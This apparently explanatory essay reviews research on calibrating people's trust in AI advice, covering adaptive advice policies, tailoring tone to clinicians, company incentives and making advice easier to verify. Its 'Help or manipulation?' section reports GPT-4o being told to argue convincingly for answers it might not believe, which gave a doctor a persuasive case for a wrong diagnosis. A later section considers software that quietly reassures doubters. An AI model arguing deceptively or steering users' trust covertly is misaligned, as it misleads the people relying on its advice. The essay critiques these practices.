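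In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies aimed at accuracy beat the standard practice of always giving a recommendation with an explanation. But the best policy for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition (p = .10). For both groups, it mostly gave advice when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. When the goal was for people to learn the task, the best policies differed between the groups (p = .002). But those policies improved learning only for people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

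So most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from adjusting to the case rather than the person. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) also found that people made better decisions and were more responsive to advice when they received it only where it was likely to help, rather than constantly. The self-rated experts in the personal finance experiment likewise stayed more open to an adviser that sometimes had no advice to give.

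### Giving people the style they prefer

A system could also change its tone to suit the user. Calisto and colleagues found that junior clinicians benefit from assertive guidance, while senior ones prefer suggestions that respect their autonomy (cited in Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*).

This could reduce under-reliance among seniors, if they reject advice because they dislike being told what to do. It looks risky for juniors, because the least experienced readers in the radiology experiments were the most likely to follow wrong advice, and a more assertive AI could make that worse. A system designed to correct trust would often do the opposite of what each group likes, for example by giving juniors more reason to hesitate.

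Zhu and colleagues gave 16 clinicians the same tool for assessing kidney patients and risky pregnancies, which charted each patient's risk and the factors behind it. Juniors used it to organise their analysis, while seniors opened more of the underlying data to challenge its reasoning. So people with different habits may be able to use the same display in their own ways, without the software having to classify them. However, the tool made clinicians more confident but not measurably more accurate, which is not an improvement in calibration.

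### Help or manipulation?

Manipulators also choose arguments according to someone's state of mind. In the experiments with simulated advice, GPT-4o wrote the supporting arguments under instructions to be convincing "even if you don't believe" the answer was correct. So a doctor who rightly doubted the AI's wrong diagnosis received a persuasive argument for it.

Srinivasan and Thomason reply that the aim is to help people notice when trust is interfering with their reasoning. They reject manipulating users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs, and they want systems to disclose that they are modelling users' trust. By that standard, the instructions given to GPT-4o and a false message that the AI is thinking are both hard to defend outside a laboratory. The language model trial came closer to meeting the standard because its arguments were reasoning the model had actually produced. A forced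 pause is easier still to justify because it doesn't change the evidence.

Once users are told that a counter-argument appears because they rated their trust at 9, they can't learn anything about the advice from the fact that it appeared. They may start to skim it, or rate their trust at 8 to avoid the delay. The argument's content can still be worth reading, but these sessions lasted about 15 to 20 minutes, too short to find out whether people would keep reading. A warning triggered by the model's own uncertainty avoids this problem because it still gives users information about the advice after they know the rule.

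### Group profiles and company incentives

A company that couldn't measure each user's trust would struggle to infer it from sex, age or party. These traits are a poor guide even to attitudes toward AI, and attitudes are a poor guide to reliance. In Pew's 2026 survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society. With equal numbers of each, software that assumed that all women and no men were pessimists would be wrong about 46.5% of people, while software that assumed nobody was a pessimist would be wrong about 39.5%.

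Personality does not predict over-reliance much better. In the first of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, over-reliers had a significantly lower need for cognition and were less open to experience, but neither difference was significant in the second, larger experiment. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* had found only marginal links between personality and over-reliance, and recommends adapting to people as they work. This avoids judging them by group averages, but the company still has a record of how easily each user can be swayed.

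Such a record is valuable to a company that earns more when people use its product more. The company could use the system to reassure doubters and quietly leave out the part that restrains enthusiasts. But Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about over-reliance, because it is liable for the resulting mistakes. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes a process the company has used to address over-reliance in several of its products.

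These examples show that companies don't always have an incentive to increase trust, but liability restrains the maker of a general chatbot less, because users rarely trace a bad decision back to the chatbot. An outside auditor could check whether a company adjusts its system only for users who trust it too much or only for those who trust it too little. The auditor would create some test users who accept everything and others who reject everything, then compare what each group sees.

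### Making advice easier to judge

The alternative is to give every user better ways to tell right advice from wrong, which requires no user profiles and no decision about who trusts the AI too much. In the experiments on learning from outcomes, quick feedback helped people do this. Participants in the trust experiments also learned the correct answer after each problem, which most real users do not. The trust-based explanations therefore added to the benefit of feedback, and nobody has shown that they would work without it.

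Output that is easy to check is another. In the alien task, recommendations came with explanations that let people check them against the rules for that patient. In the second half of the session in the first experiment, careful users followed only 22% of the wrong recommendations, but 58% of the recommendations that worked and were not the best available. Apparently they checked that the medicine would treat the alien, but not whether another would be better. A loan officer who checks that a recommendation complies with the bank's rules could likewise miss a better offer for the customer.

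Sources need checking too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. Software could let users check a source in seconds by showing the exact passage beside the claim.

Neither approach helps much with people who won't consider the advice at all. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which some users kept rejecting predictions from a model that was substantially more accurate than people, even when the model explained its predictions. An officer who dismisses every recommendation unread will not open the source or read the supporting argument. He might learn something if the bank recorded his decisions first and later gave him a list of the cases where the system had disagreed with him and been right.
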